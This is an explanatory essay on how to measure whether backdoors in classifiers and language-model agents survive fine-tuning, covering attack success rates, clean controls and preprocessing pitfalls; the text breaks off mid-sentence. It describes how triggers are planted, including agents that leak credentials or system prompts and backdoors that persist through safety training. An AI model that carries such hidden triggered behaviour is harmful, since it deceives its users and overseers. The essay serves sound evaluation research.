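# Measuring whether backdoors survive fine-tuning, and how the measurements go wrong

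## Backdoors, fine-tuning and what a persistence study compares

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Most people who use a large model download its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from someone else and train them further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning. If the downloaded weights contain a backdoor, fine-tuning may remove it or leave it working.

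Published results conflict on whether backdoors survive fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022), Sha, He and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning is enough to mitigate backdoors in image classifiers. Hubinger and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that backdoors which make a language model write insecure code stayed active through safety training. Both can be right, because each result holds for a particular backdoor, model and fine-tuning method, and changing the method alone may be enough to reverse the result.

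Two studies of text classifiers show how small the change can be. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, planted a simple backdoor in the language model BERT and fine-tuned the model for three passes through a dataset of sentences from film reviews. The trigger still worked on 100% of test sentences. Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, planted a close variant of that backdoor and fine-tuned for three passes through the same dataset, but with five times the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The trigger worked on 12% of test sentences.

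### The attacker and the victim

Suppose an attacker wants a sentiment classifier, which labels film reviews as positive or negative, to call a review positive whenever it contains the meaningless word "cf". The word is the trigger, and "positive" is the target label. The attacker takes a pre-trained language model and trains it on a mixture of ordinary reviews with their correct labels and negative reviews with "cf" inserted and the label switched to positive. The attacker publishes the weights. The victim downloads them, fine-tunes on clean reviews, checks the accuracy and puts the classifier to use. When Kurita and colleagues ran an attack of this type, inserting "cf" into a sentence about a "lifeless movie" raised the model's confidence that the sentence was positive from 0.10% to 100%.

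The attacker picks a rare word as the trigger because a common one such as "the" would set off the backdoor in ordinary text, where the victim would notice, and fine-tuning would probably overwrite it. The attacker usually doesn't have the victim's data and has to use a substitute, such as reviews from another website.

The two roles go back at least to *BadNets* (2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a road-sign classifier to read a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign. Their attacker wants the model to be accurate on the victim's own test data but wrong when the trigger is present. High accuracy helps hide the backdoor, since the victim's test data contain no triggers. More recently, *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a model that leaks its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) when the length of the input meets a certain condition. After fine-tuning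 to sort news articles, the model still leaked on about 40% of triggered inputs. It sorted news with 91.55% accuracy, against 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from clean weights, so a victim checking only accuracy would not have noticed the backdoor.

In a language model that writes text or operates tools, the attacker plants a target behaviour instead of a target label. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents that upload the user's credentials to the attacker when a file contains a certain comment.

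### Why clean fine-tuning might spare a backdoor, or erase it

Fine-tuning adjusts weights to reduce the error on the victim's examples. None of those examples contains "cf", so calling a "cf" review positive never adds to that error. Kurita and colleagues point out that the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, gets almost no adjustment. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) made the same argument about neurons in *Fine-Pruning*. In the image and speech networks they examined, some neurons activated on the trigger but not on clean inputs, and gradient descent, the standard training procedure, does not update a neuron that no training example activates. Fine-tuning their traffic-sign detector on clean images lowered the backdoor's success rate only from 99.1% to 92.1%. In the experiments in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024), ordinary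 fine-tuning also tended to keep the weights in a region where the backdoor still worked.

But "cf" does not produce the label by itself. Its embedding passes through layers that every other word also uses, and fine-tuning changes those layers. Li and colleagues describe the result as catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning during later training. Kurita and colleagues estimate that a training step of size $\eta$ changes the backdoor loss $L_P$, which is low when the backdoor works, by roughly $-\eta\,\nabla L_P^{\top}\nabla L_{FT}$, where $L_{FT}$ is the loss on the victim's task. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, $L_P$ rises and the backdoor weakens. If they are unrelated, the product is near zero and the step barely affects the backdoor. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that when the losses are strongly convex (bowl-shaped,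 with a single lowest point), enough fine-tuning on clean data from the original distribution brings the weights arbitrarily close to those of a clean model. The losses of neural networks do not have this shape, so the proof does not cover them, but backdoors did fade over successive updates in the image classifiers the paper tested. The dormant-neuron argument is not conclusive either, since the fine-tuning that barely affected Liu and colleagues' traffic-sign backdoor cut the success rate of one in a face-recognition network from 100% to zero.

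### What the victim trains

The outcome therefore depends on the adaptation regime: which weights the victim trains, on what data, with what settings and for how long.

In the lightest regime, the victim freezes the encoder, the body of the network that turns an input into an internal representation, and trains only a new output layer on top of it. Gu and colleagues did something similar when they adapted a classifier of American road signs to Swedish ones. They kept the convolutional layers, which extract visual features, and retrained the three layers above them from scratch. The trigger still has the same effect inside the frozen layers, but the new layer may not connect that effect to the attacker's target. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023), tuning only the output layer readily removed backdoors when attackers had poisoned 10% of the original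 training data, because triggered and clean inputs had clearly separate representations. When attackers had poisoned 1%, the representations were mixed together and tuning the output layer was not enough.

Full fine-tuning trains every weight, which gives the victim's data the most scope to disturb a backdoor. It also needs the most computing resources for a large model.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the usual way to fine-tune a model while training fewer numbers. It leaves the original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and learns a correction, so that the model computes with $W' = W + sBA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices and $s$ is a scaling factor. If $W$ has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, it holds about a million numbers; with a rank of 8, $B$ and $A$ together hold 16,384. But LoRA can be less effective than full fine-tuning at removing a backdoor. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong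 and Chen (2026) backdoored the language model RoBERTa with the trigger word "mn" and fine-tuned it to classify film reviews. The trigger still worked on 13.75% of inputs after full fine-tuning and on 99.74% after LoRA, at nearly the same accuracy on clean reviews (95.42% and 95.71%). They attribute the gap less to the low rank than to the correction being weak relative to the original weights and acting in directions poorly suited to overriding the trigger. The gap almost disappeared when they fine-tuned the same kind of model to judge whether sentences are grammatical. The trigger then worked on 99.86% of inputs after full fine-tuning and on 100% after LoRA.

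Fine-tuning regimes for chat models and agents also differ in their training signal. This choice is separate from which weights to train, so any of the methods below can use full updates or LoRA.

- **Supervised fine-tuning** shows the model example responses and trains it to reproduce them. The correction applies token by token (a token is a word or part of one), as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains.
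- **Preference training** uses judgements about which of several answers is better. In the classic version, people rank answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model then trains to score well with that second model. Direct preference optimisation does without the scoring model and trains straight on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, as Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, sets out for non-specialists.
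- **Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards** lets the model attempt a task and scores the attempt by an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. If no prompt contains the trigger, nothing sets off the planted behaviour, so the model never receives a bad score for it.

Developers often chain these methods. According to Zhan and colleagues, the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 from another company's model, Kimi K2.5, through further pre-training, a short supervised stage and large-scale reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues tested a simplified chain of this kind on models of three sizes. Supervised fine-tuning cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7%, and reinforcement learning then left it at 7%, 20% and 8%. Each figure rests on 100 triggered test cases, so the one-point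 changes are not meaningful, but the large drop during supervised fine-tuning is clear. Measuring only at the start and end of the chain would not have shown which stage weakened the backdoor.

### The basic experiment

In a persistence study, researchers plant a backdoor in a model, measure its effect, fine-tune the model on clean data and measure again. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the attacker's target output, excluding inputs for which that output is already correct. Persistence is how much of the backdoor's effect remains after the victim fine-tunes the model under a stated training regime.

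Measuring ASR before fine-tuning keeps researchers from crediting fine-tuning with removing a backdoor that never worked well. Luong and Chen included only models with a starting ASR above 95%. The speech-recognition backdoor of Liu and colleagues started at 77%, so the 43.5% that remained after fine-tuning was more than half of the original rate.

The researcher then repeats the fine-tuning and the tests with a clean control, a model that never had the backdoor. That gives four numbers. For the sentiment classifier, each is the share of negative reviews that the fine-tuned model calls positive:

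| | Negative reviews as written | The same reviews with "cf" inserted |
|---|---|---|
| **Backdoored model** | The false trigger rate. A low value rules out a model that calls nearly everything positive, trigger or no trigger. | The ASR. A high value rules out removal, provided that the other three cells are low. |
| **Clean control** | The ordinary error rate. A value like the one above it rules out the planting as a cause of extra mistakes on normal text. | The effect of the word itself. A low value rules out that a stray "cf" confuses any classifier. |

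The bottom right cell is easy to leave out, but it changes how the others should be interpreted. Kurita and colleagues' clean control classified 4.2% of triggered negative reviews as positive. In Li and colleagues' experiment with the higher learning rate, the clean control's rate was 8.9%. The backdoored model's rate was 12%, only about three points higher, so by this test very little of the backdoor was left.

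Gu and colleagues measured all four cells for their Swedish road signs. Their attack aimed to cause any wrong answer, not a particular one, so they recorded accuracy, and a larger drop means a more successful attack. The backdoored model scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, a drop of 13.3 points. The clean control fell from 72.7% to 70.2%, a drop of 2.5 points, which leaves 10.8 points attributable to the backdoor. The correction is much larger for warning signs alone, where the trigger lowered accuracy by 22.6 points in the backdoored model and 17.3 points in the clean control.

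## Computing attack success rate against the right controls

The attack success rate is a fraction, and published papers differ on which test inputs they count in it. Call the target label $t$. Let $y_i$ be the true label of test input $x_i$, and let $\tau(x_i)$ be that input with the trigger added. For a classifier $f$,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\#\{i : y_i \neq t \text{ and } f(\tau(x_i)) = t\}}{\#\{i : y_i \neq t\}}$$

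Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target label, counting only inputs whose true label is not the target. Kurita and colleagues call this the label flip rate. To measure it for sentiment, they inserted a trigger word into every negative sentence in a held-out set and counted how many the fine-tuned model classified as positive. If 380 of 400 negative sentences are classified as positive, the ASR is 95%. Li and colleagues use the same formula, as does *BITE* (2022), a paper on text backdoors. The formula applies only if the victim's task includes the target label. A victim who sorts news stories by topic, for example, has no "positive" class.

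### Inputs that already belong to the target

Even after fine-tuning has completely removed a backdoor, an accurate classifier still gives the target label to images that belong to the target class. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes. A researcher who adds the trigger to all of them and counts target predictions will measure an ASR of 10%. Excluding the 100 target-class images gives an ASR of 0% (0 of 900). On a balanced two-class task such as sentiment classification, including the target class would give an ASR of 50%.

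If the target class makes up a share $\pi$ of the test set, and the trigger doesn't disturb those inputs, the mistake adds $\pi(1-\text{ASR})$ to the true figure. In the ten-class example, that is half a percentage point when the true ASR is 95%, and ten percentage points when it is zero. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, keep the target class in so that the denominator is the same whichever class is the target, and they note that the difference is small, especially when the ASR is near 100%. This is reasonable for detecting backdoors by searching for triggers with a very high ASR, but persistence studies often measure backdoors that fine-tuning has weakened, where the error is larger.

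Some published baselines probably count correctly classified images of the target class as attack successes. *BadEncoder* (2021) trained classifiers on backdoored image encoders and reported the share of all triggered test images that were classified as the target. Classifiers built on clean encoders scored 10.38% and 12.30% on two datasets with ten equally sized classes, and 2.79% and 1.67% on a dataset with 43 kinds of traffic sign. The ten-class figures are close to the 10% that a classifier would score with no attack, just by recognizing the target class correctly.

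Other variants of the fraction cause different problems. The formula in *Behavior Backdoor for Deep Learning Models* (2024) leaves target-class inputs out of the numerator but divides by the whole test set, so a perfect attack on ten balanced classes would score 90%. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) computes ASR only on inputs that the backdoored model classified correctly before the trigger was added. This excludes ordinary mistakes, but if fine-tuning changes which inputs the model classifies correctly, the ASRs before and after fine-tuning cover different inputs. A count with no denominator can hide a weak attack. *CorruptEncoder* (2022) says that the results of one earlier attack on image encoders had been reported as counts, which came to an ASR of less than 10%.

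### Correcting for the clean control

Even with the right denominator, a model with no backdoor rarely has an ASR of zero. Kurita and colleagues' clean control had an ASR of 4.2%. A backdoored model with an ASR of 5% would exceed that by about three sentences in every 400, which is no evidence that the backdoor survived.

The control's rate depends on the task and the fine-tuning settings. In the same paper, it was 7.3% for detecting toxic posts but only 0.4% for detecting spam, so an ASR of 5% on spam would be evidence of a backdoor. When Kurita and colleagues raised the learning rate and cut the batch size (the number of examples per training step), the control's rate rose from 4.2% to 6.3% for sentiment and from 7.3% to 13.9% for toxicity. A control fine-tuned with different settings can therefore be off by several percentage points.

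A corrected score can take the control into account. Suppose the backdoor still works on a fraction $p$ of the non-target inputs, and the model treats the rest as the clean control would, sending a fraction $c$ of them to the target by mistake. The observed ASR is then $A = p + (1-p)c$, and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{A - c}{1 - c}$$

For an observed ASR of 50% and a control of 4%, the corrected score is 0.46/0.96, or 47.9%. With a control of 30% it is 0.20/0.70, or 28.6%. The correction matters most when the observed ASR is low:

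| Observed ASR | Corrected, control at 4% | Corrected, control at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% | −35.7% |
| 35% | 32.3% | 7.1% |
| 50% | 47.9% | 28.6% |
| 90% | 89.6% | 85.7% |

In the higher-learning-rate experiment by Li and colleagues, the control had an ASR of 8.9%. Correcting for this lowers the simple backdoor's ASR from 12.0% to 3.4%. It lowers the ASR of a second backdoor, built with a method from Kurita and colleagues, from 18.0% to 10.0%.

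A control of 30% is realistic. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, tested attacks that use sentence structure as the trigger, rewriting the whole sentence to fit a certain grammatical template. On film reviews, these rewritten sentences fooled a clean BERT model 25.46% of the time and a clean LSTM, an older type of network, 47.59% of the time. They propose reporting the absolute difference between the ASRs of the backdoored and clean models. This is simpler than the corrected score, but its maximum falls as the control rises. With a control of 47.59%, a perfect backdoor scores only 52.41 points. Taking the absolute value also hides the sign, so a backdoored model that makes fewer such mistakes than the control would appear to have a working backdoor.

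Negative scores are worth keeping. If a backdoor is gone, chance will put the corrected score slightly above zero in some runs and slightly below in others, so replacing the negative values with zero would make the average look like a small surviving backdoor. A large negative score, such as the −35.7% in the table, more likely means that the two models differ in some other way, for instance how readily they predict the target at all.

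Biologists used this formula long before backdoor research began. They call it Abbott's formula and use it in insecticide trials to allow for insects that would have died anyway. Rosenheim and Hoy (1989), in *Confidence intervals for the Abbott's formula correction of bioassay data*, criticised correcting the estimate while keeping the uncorrected estimate's margin of error, which makes the result look more reliable than it is. The control also has its own error. With 400 test inputs, an ASR of 5% and a control of 4% differ by one point, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.5 points if the two models' mistakes are independent. Dividing by $1-c$ enlarges the error further, by a factor of 1.4 when the control is 30%.

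### The false trigger rate

A classifier that predicts the target class for every input has an ASR of 100%, with or without the trigger. Kurita and colleagues kept some clean examples of the other class in their poisoned training data to prevent this, but one of their spam filters seems to have come close to it anyway. Its ASR was 97.1%, but its macro F1 on clean emails (an accuracy measure that weights both classes equally) was 41.0, against 99.0 for the control. A two-class model that always predicts the same class can't score above 50 on this measure, so 41.0 is consistent with a filter that lets nearly everything through. Another of their attacks on the same task had an ASR of 57.8% and a macro F1 of 98.8, so ranking the two by ASR alone would put the broken filter above the working backdoor.

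The false trigger rate, the same fraction computed on the same inputs without the trigger, detects this. If the ASR is 60% and the false trigger rate is 55%, most of the apparent success comes from the model's tendency to predict the target even without the trigger. Fine-tuning alone can produce this tendency. In *BadEncoder*, classifiers built on clean encoders assigned 37.53% and 46.11% of triggered house-number images to the target digit, which the paper attributes to that digit being the most common in an unbalanced dataset. These classifiers were also right on fewer than 60% of clean images, so many of their errors may have been predictions of that digit.

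The result also depends on the choice of trigger-free inputs. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested 5,000 general-purpose queries. In one model, backdoors with a one-word trigger went off on 1.2% of them, and those with a five-word trigger on 0.1%. General queries are an easy test, though, because they rarely resemble the trigger. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used closer comparisons in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, which studied command-line agents with a backdoor that downloads and runs an attacker's script. They gave the agents the same tasks without the trigger, and also with a harmless identifier in its place. The agents produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of these samples, and clean models never produced it, with or without the trigger.

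Part of a trigger can also set off a backdoor, especially when the trigger is a long sentence containing common phrases. Li and colleagues checked for this with a trigger made of two rare words. When they inserted only one of the two, accuracy stayed within half a point of accuracy on clean text.

### Triggers that damage the input

The trigger in *BadEncoder* is a 10-by-10-pixel white square on a 32-by-32-pixel image, so it covers nearly a tenth of the picture. Kurita and colleagues inserted one word into film-review sentences averaging 11 words, three into posts averaging 32, and 30 into emails averaging 328, also roughly a tenth of the length each time. Changes of this size can alter a prediction by hiding or diluting the content, but they don't always. The clean spam filter had the lowest control rate of the three text classifiers even with 30 inserted words, perhaps because, as Kurita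 and colleagues suggest, spam in that dataset is very easy to recognise.

Triggers that rewrite the whole text inflate the attack success rate more. When Shen and colleagues tested writing styles as triggers, such as poetry or Shakespearean English, clean models already gave the attacker's label to between 79% and 91% of the rewritten texts. They found two causes. Some rewritten texts, including about a fifth of the film reviews turned into poetry, were unlike anything in the training data. Others had changed in meaning, so the attacker's label was now correct. Comparing against a clean model helps with both problems, but if that model already gives the attacker's label to 90% of the inputs, only the remaining 10% can reveal a backdoor. When the meaning has changed, it is better to relabel the text or drop it from the test.

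Damage matters even more when researchers count any wrong output as a success. *When the World Lies* (2026) attacked world models, networks that predict the results of actions so that a controller can plan. As a control, it tested the trigger patch on clean world models that had gone through the same fine-tuning. The patch reduced the controller's success rate on the Reacher task from 81% to 52%, although no backdoor was present. On three other planning tasks, the drop was between zero and eight points. The controller showed no tendency towards the attacker's chosen action on any of the tasks, so a score based on that action would correctly be zero. A score based on failure would wrongly add 29 points to the attack's measured success on Reacher.

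For classifiers, robust accuracy helps to tell recovery from damage. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the share of triggered inputs that still get their true label. If fine-tuning removes a backdoor cleanly, the ASR falls and robust accuracy rises to about the level of ordinary accuracy. If both are low, the triggered inputs are going to a third class. One result in *BadEncoder* shows why this is worth checking. The encoder makes triggered images resemble a reference picture supplied by the attacker, and with one picture of a truck the reported ASR was only 0.23%. Real trucks made up a tenth of the test images, so a trigger with no effect would have scored about 10%. The trigger must have been moving even real trucks into another class, probably because the classifier had misclassified the reference picture.

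The clean control can't show whether the backdoored model has become sensitive to foreign patches or words in general. To test that, a researcher gives it random triggers of the same size, such as a square of random pixels in the same corner or the same number of other rare words in the same positions. If the real trigger has an ASR of 40% and most random ones reach 35%, the model is reacting mainly to the disturbance. Several random triggers are better than one because they show how much the rate varies by chance. Kurita and colleagues ran a similar test on a large scale by computing the label flip rate of every word in the model's vocabulary. For sentiment and toxicity, the planted words had much higher flip rates than other words of similar rarity. For spam, where the attack was weaker, the difference was less clear.

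The random triggers have to be drawn at random, not found by searching for inputs that work. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 ordinary models for inputs that behave like triggers and found 315. Adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the predictions for 90% of test reviews in a sentiment model that nobody had attacked. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made an image classifier assign 93.82% of test images to one class. Finding a working trigger in a fine-tuned model therefore doesn't by itself show that the planted backdoor survived, because the same search might find one in a clean model.

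### Triggers lost in preprocessing

A low ASR can also mean that the trigger never reached the model intact. Before an input reaches the model, the victim's software usually resizes or crops images, cuts long texts and converts text into tokens. If researchers add the trigger before these steps, the software may shrink, remove or alter it. The ASR then falls even if fine-tuning left the backdoor untouched.

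Resizing an image after the trigger is added shrinks the trigger too. *BadEncoder* reduces the images in one dataset from 96 by 96 pixels to 32 by 32. A 10-pixel square added before such a reduction would reach the model about 3 pixels wide. *SoK* (2023) compared image triggers and found that trigger size affects the ASR more than the share of training data poisoned, so shrinking a trigger to a third of its width could change the ASR considerably. Cropping can remove the trigger entirely. Software that scales an image to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 discards 16 pixels on every side, including all of a 10-pixel square in the corner.

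With text, the position of the trigger and the number of copies both matter. A trigger at the end of a long email disappears if the software keeps only the beginning. If copies are scattered at random, some survive, but there may be too few to work. For example, cutting an average-length email from Kurita and colleagues' experiments to its first 100 words would leave about eight of the 30 inserted words. Because a text trigger may need several copies to work, *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) measures an attack by the smallest number of insertions that flips a text.

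Text cleaning can change a trigger without visible sign. Some triggers in *BadNL* (2020) are invisible characters such as the zero-width space, which many cleaning tools delete. One trigger used by Hu and colleagues is a row of ten half-width Japanese full stops. A common form of Unicode normalisation, which replaces variant characters with standard ones, would turn them into ordinary Japanese full stops, so the model would receive different tokens from those it was trained on.

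Researchers can check for all of this by counting how many triggered inputs still contain the trigger just before they enter the model. They can also run triggered inputs through the victim's preprocessing and into the backdoored model before any fine-tuning. If the ASR has already dropped from 100% to 40%, fine-tuning can't have caused that 60-point drop.

It is then useful to report the ASR twice, once with the trigger added before preprocessing and once with it added afterwards. Adding the trigger before preprocessing shows how vulnerable this victim is to an attacker who can only submit ordinary inputs. Adding it afterwards tests whether the backdoor is still in the weights, where it could work again if the victim changed the image size or text limit, or passed the model to someone with different software.

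## Scoring when the target label does not exist in the downstream task

The attack success rate requires a target label, which the victim's fine-tuning may remove from the model. For example, the stop-sign backdoor of Gu and colleagues has the target "speed limit". A victim who adapts their American classifier to Swedish signs replaces its three-class output layer with a five-class one: information, mandatory, prohibitory, warning and other. The new model cannot predict "speed limit", so the attack success rate is undefined rather than zero.

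The trigger may still affect the new model. It might cause scattered mistakes, or it might make the model classify every sign with the trigger as the same Swedish class. Any wrong answer may be enough for an attacker who wants self-driving cars to misread signs, but one who wants a spam filter to let certain emails through has to control the prediction.

Common measures differ in which of these effects they can detect. Take a test set with ten equally large classes and a classifier that is right on 90% of ordinary images, with its errors spread evenly:

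| Effect of the trigger | Triggered accuracy | Share of triggered images in the commonest class | ASR for the class the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | about 10% | about 1% |
| Random answers | 10% | about 10% | 10% |
| One constant answer, not the one the attacker wants | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| One constant answer, the one the attacker wants | 10% | 100% | 100% |

Triggered accuracy, also called robust accuracy, can't distinguish random answers from full control by the attacker. The share of triggered inputs assigned to the most common class shows whether the answer is constant, but not whether the attacker wanted it. The ASR for one class does show that, but it is 0% when a strong backdoor leads to a different class.

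### Counting wrong answers

For the Swedish signs, Gu and colleagues measured how much the sticker lowered accuracy. This suited the attack, because they apparently transferred a model trained to give a random wrong answer to any sign with a sticker, rather than the stop-sign version.

The same measure can be computed before the transfer. On American signs, the sticker lowered the backdoored model's accuracy from 86.4% to 1.3% and the control's from 90.0% to 82.0%. The backdoor therefore accounts for 77.1 points of the drop, compared with 10.8 points on Swedish signs after the transfer. The comparison is rough because the tasks have different numbers of classes, but most of the effect did not carry over.

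Accuracy fell in all five Swedish classes, by between 8.3 and 22.6 points, which looks more like disruption than steering towards a particular class. If the sticker had steered signs towards one of the five classes, signs that really belonged to that class should have been no harder to classify. This isn't conclusive, because the sticker could have steered signs towards the detector's "no sign" output instead. Counting how often the detector gave each output for the misclassified signs would settle the question.

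The paper's abstract gives a larger drop in accuracy, 25%. This seems to come from a strengthened version of the attack, which classified 45.1% of triggered signs correctly, 25.1 points below the control. But that version was also less accurate on clean signs, at 68.3%, so the sticker lowered its accuracy by 23.2 points. In the strongest version, accuracy on triggered signs fell by a further 14.3 points, to 30.8%, but the gap between clean and triggered signs grew by only 5.4 points, so most of the additional loss also affected clean signs.

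*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) studies backdoors hidden in the code that defines a network's structure, not in its weights. It reports accuracy without the trigger, accuracy with it, and the first divided by the second. On a standard set of photographs in ten classes, a clean model scored 81.4% without the trigger and 77.8% with it, a ratio of 1.05. A model with an architectural backdoor scored 80.2% and 10.0%, a ratio of 8.02.

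Random guessing among ten equal classes would give a triggered accuracy of 10%, and the paper describes the result as random guessing. Predicting the same class for every image would also give 10%. When Bober-Irizar and colleagues trained a model with this backdoor to recognise 12 celebrities, the trigger made it label every image as Will Smith. This is more than disruption but less than full control, because the attacker can't choose the class in advance. An attacker who can query the finished model could find out which class it is.

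Triggered accuracy can also change while the backdoor stays equally strong. When Bober-Irizar and colleagues fine-tuned a German road-sign classifier on Belgian signs, the class that the trigger forced occasionally switched, which changed triggered accuracy. If that class switches from one with 5% of the test images to one with 15%, triggered accuracy triples, even though the trigger still works on every image. The ratio of clean to triggered accuracy also depends on the number of classes. For a classifier with 80% clean accuracy, a trigger that forces one constant answer gives a ratio of 8 with ten equal classes but only 1.6 with two, so ratios from different tasks are not comparable.

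### Testing on tasks that contain the target

Another approach is to choose a victim whose task includes the attacker's target. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, call their version a latent backdoor. The target is a class that the released model lacks but the attacker expects the victim to add. For example, the attacker might release a model that recognises celebrities, with a backdoor aimed at an employee of a company that will later train the model on its own staff. Once the victim adds that person, the ASR has its usual meaning. Their ASR was 96.6% for handwritten digits and 100% for road signs, faces and irises.

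These figures apply only to victims who add the right class and freeze the layers that contain the backdoor. Yao and colleagues' argument for why the backdoor survives depends on both conditions. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) reports that this attack's ASR drops from 99% to 0% when the victim trains every layer.

The choice of test images matters too. Yao and colleagues added the trigger to images from the attacker's source, so a model that the victim had trained on the digits 5 to 9 was tested on triggered images of the digits 0 to 4. None of these images belongs to the target class, but the model has to assign one of its five labels to each. If the target is a random digit, a model without a backdoor will choose it 20% of the time on average. That control rate makes little difference to an ASR of 96.6%, but it could matter in a harder version of the experiment,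 in which the attacker had only one image of the target and the ASR averaged 46.6%. Correcting for a control rate of 20% would lower that to 33%. The true figure may be closer to 46.6%, because Yao and colleagues also report that success rates matched when they used the victim's own kind of test images, for which the control rate should be much lower. Their main results give the accuracy of models built from clean weights but not how often those models predict the target.

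Jin and colleagues tested several attacks on tasks that share a class, such as "parking lot" in two collections of aerial photographs. They report two versions of the ASR. The conventional one is the share of all triggered images that the model assigns to the target. The stricter one, which they call the flip rate, is the share of images from other classes that the model assigns to the target only when the trigger is present.

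Conventional ASR and flip rate can differ widely. One task is to label images of lymph-node tissue as "tumour" or "no tumour", with "no tumour" as the target. After full fine-tuning, the latent backdoor had a conventional ASR of 57.02% but a flip rate of only 1.89%. Nearly all of its apparent successes were images that belonged to the target class or that the model would have assigned to it anyway. Three stronger attacks had similar conventional ASRs, between 87.75% and 91.94%, but their flip rates ranged from 58.34% to 71.81%.

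A flip rate still needs a clean control because it counts only the images that move to the target, not those that move away. If a harmless patch moves 3% of the images from other classes to the target and an equal number away from it, the flip rate is 3% even though the net effect is zero.

A backdoor may fail to transfer even when both tasks have a label with the same name. Jin and colleagues planted a backdoor using photographs of house numbers and measured a flip rate of 45.22% when the victim also trained on house numbers, but 0.04% when the victim trained on handwritten digits. The target digit existed in both tasks, so the ASR was well defined in both, but the result from one task would not have reliably predicted the result from the other.

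### Specifying the target with an example

*BadEncoder* specifies the target with a reference picture instead of a label. The attacker finds a picture of a class that the victim is likely to use, such as "truck". The label comes from the classifier that the victim trains on top of the encoder.

The attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on the reference picture. With three pictures of trucks, the ASR was 99.73%, 11.64% and 0.23%, while accuracy on clean images stayed within about half a point. Using all three together gave 99.24%. A low ASR can mean that the encoder no longer links the trigger to the reference picture, or that the victim's classifier doesn't recognise the picture as a truck. *BadEncoder* avoids the second problem in its main experiments by assuming that the classifier labels the reference picture correctly, but a victim's fine-tuning can change that label.

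A researcher can separate the two explanations by measuring how many triggered images receive the same label as the reference picture, whatever that label is. If the ASR for "truck" is 0.2% but 95% of triggered images get the same label as the truck picture, the backdoor is intact but leads to the wrong class. If few triggered images get that label, the link between the trigger and the reference picture has weakened.

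This ambiguity affects one result in the study by Sha and colleagues. Using the code from *BadEncoder*, they found an ASR of only 0.2% for one pair of datasets, even when they froze the encoder and trained only the classifier. *BadEncoder* reports 98.51% for the same pair. Sha and colleagues take the low figure as a sign that the attack is unstable, but a misclassified reference picture could also explain it. For another pair, the ASR was 99.8% with a frozen encoder and 12.7% after one pass of full fine-tuning, which is close to the 10.38% that *BadEncoder* reports for its clean control. The evidence that fine-tuning weakened the backdoor is therefore much stronger for this second pair.

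### Finding the label afterwards

Some attackers don't choose a target label. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) presents NeuBA, an attack that ties each of six triggers to a fixed vector inside the model. The victim's new output layer turns each vector into a label. Since that layer starts from random weights, the same trigger may produce the label "positive" after one fine-tuning run and "negative" after another that differs only in its random seed.

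Zhang and colleagues therefore identify the label after fine-tuning. They give the model an input that contains only the trigger and take its prediction as the trigger's label. They then add the trigger to test inputs from other classes and compute the ASR for that label. In a BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews, the ASR was 100% for "positive" and 93.0% for "negative".

An advantage of this procedure is that it chooses the label without using the scored inputs. But a classifier gives a lone trigger some label even if the backdoor is gone, so identifying a label this way is not evidence of a backdoor. The evidence comes from comparing the subsequent ASR with that of a clean control on the same triggers and labels. Zhang and colleagues leave the clean models' ASR blank in their main results.

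A high ASR for the label that a trigger happens to produce doesn't mean that the attacker can produce any label they choose. If each of the six triggers led to a random class independently, the chance of at least one leading to a particular class would be 82% in a four-class task and 13% in a 43-class task. But the triggers may not be independent. In an image model with batch normalisation, a common technique for stabilising training, all six led to the same class in two of three tasks. The ASR for that class was 100%, but no trigger reached the other class. It is therefore worth reporting how many of the victim's classes the triggers can reach, as well as how reliably they reach them.

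Jin and colleagues' later test of NeuBA shows why a misclassification rate is not enough. On the tissue images, the fine-tuned model misclassified 15.66% of triggered images and 15.61% of clean ones (a clean accuracy of 84.39%), so the trigger raised the error rate by only 0.05 percentage points. The flip rate towards "no tumour" was 0.34%. If the trigger had instead been pushing images towards "tumour", the misclassification rate should have risen well above the clean error rate.

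### How selection inflates the score

A simpler way to find the label is to run the triggered test set through the fine-tuned model and pick whichever class comes up most often. The score then has a floor. If $s_c$ is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to class $c$, the shares of the $K$ classes add up to 1, so

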